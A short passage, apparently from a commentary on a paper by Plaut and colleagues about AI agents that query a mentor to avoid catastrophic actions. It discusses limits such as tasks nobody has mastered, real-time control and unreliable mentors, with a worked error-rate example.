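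I find this reply convincing for surgery or driving, but it does not cover tasks that nobody has mastered, such as driving the Mars rover on unexplored slopes. The mentor also has to answer in time, which no person could do for Vignola and colleagues' race car at 60 commands a second. For high-stakes uses without a mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues suggest it may be better not to build the application.

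The agent cannot independently check that its mentor is safe, either. Suppose a mentor recommends a fatal action once in 10,000 answers. In the one-variable example, about three of the roughly 32,000 questions would draw such an answer, and the first would end the run. The theorem still holds, because the mentor acting alone for a million steps would have made about 100 such errors.
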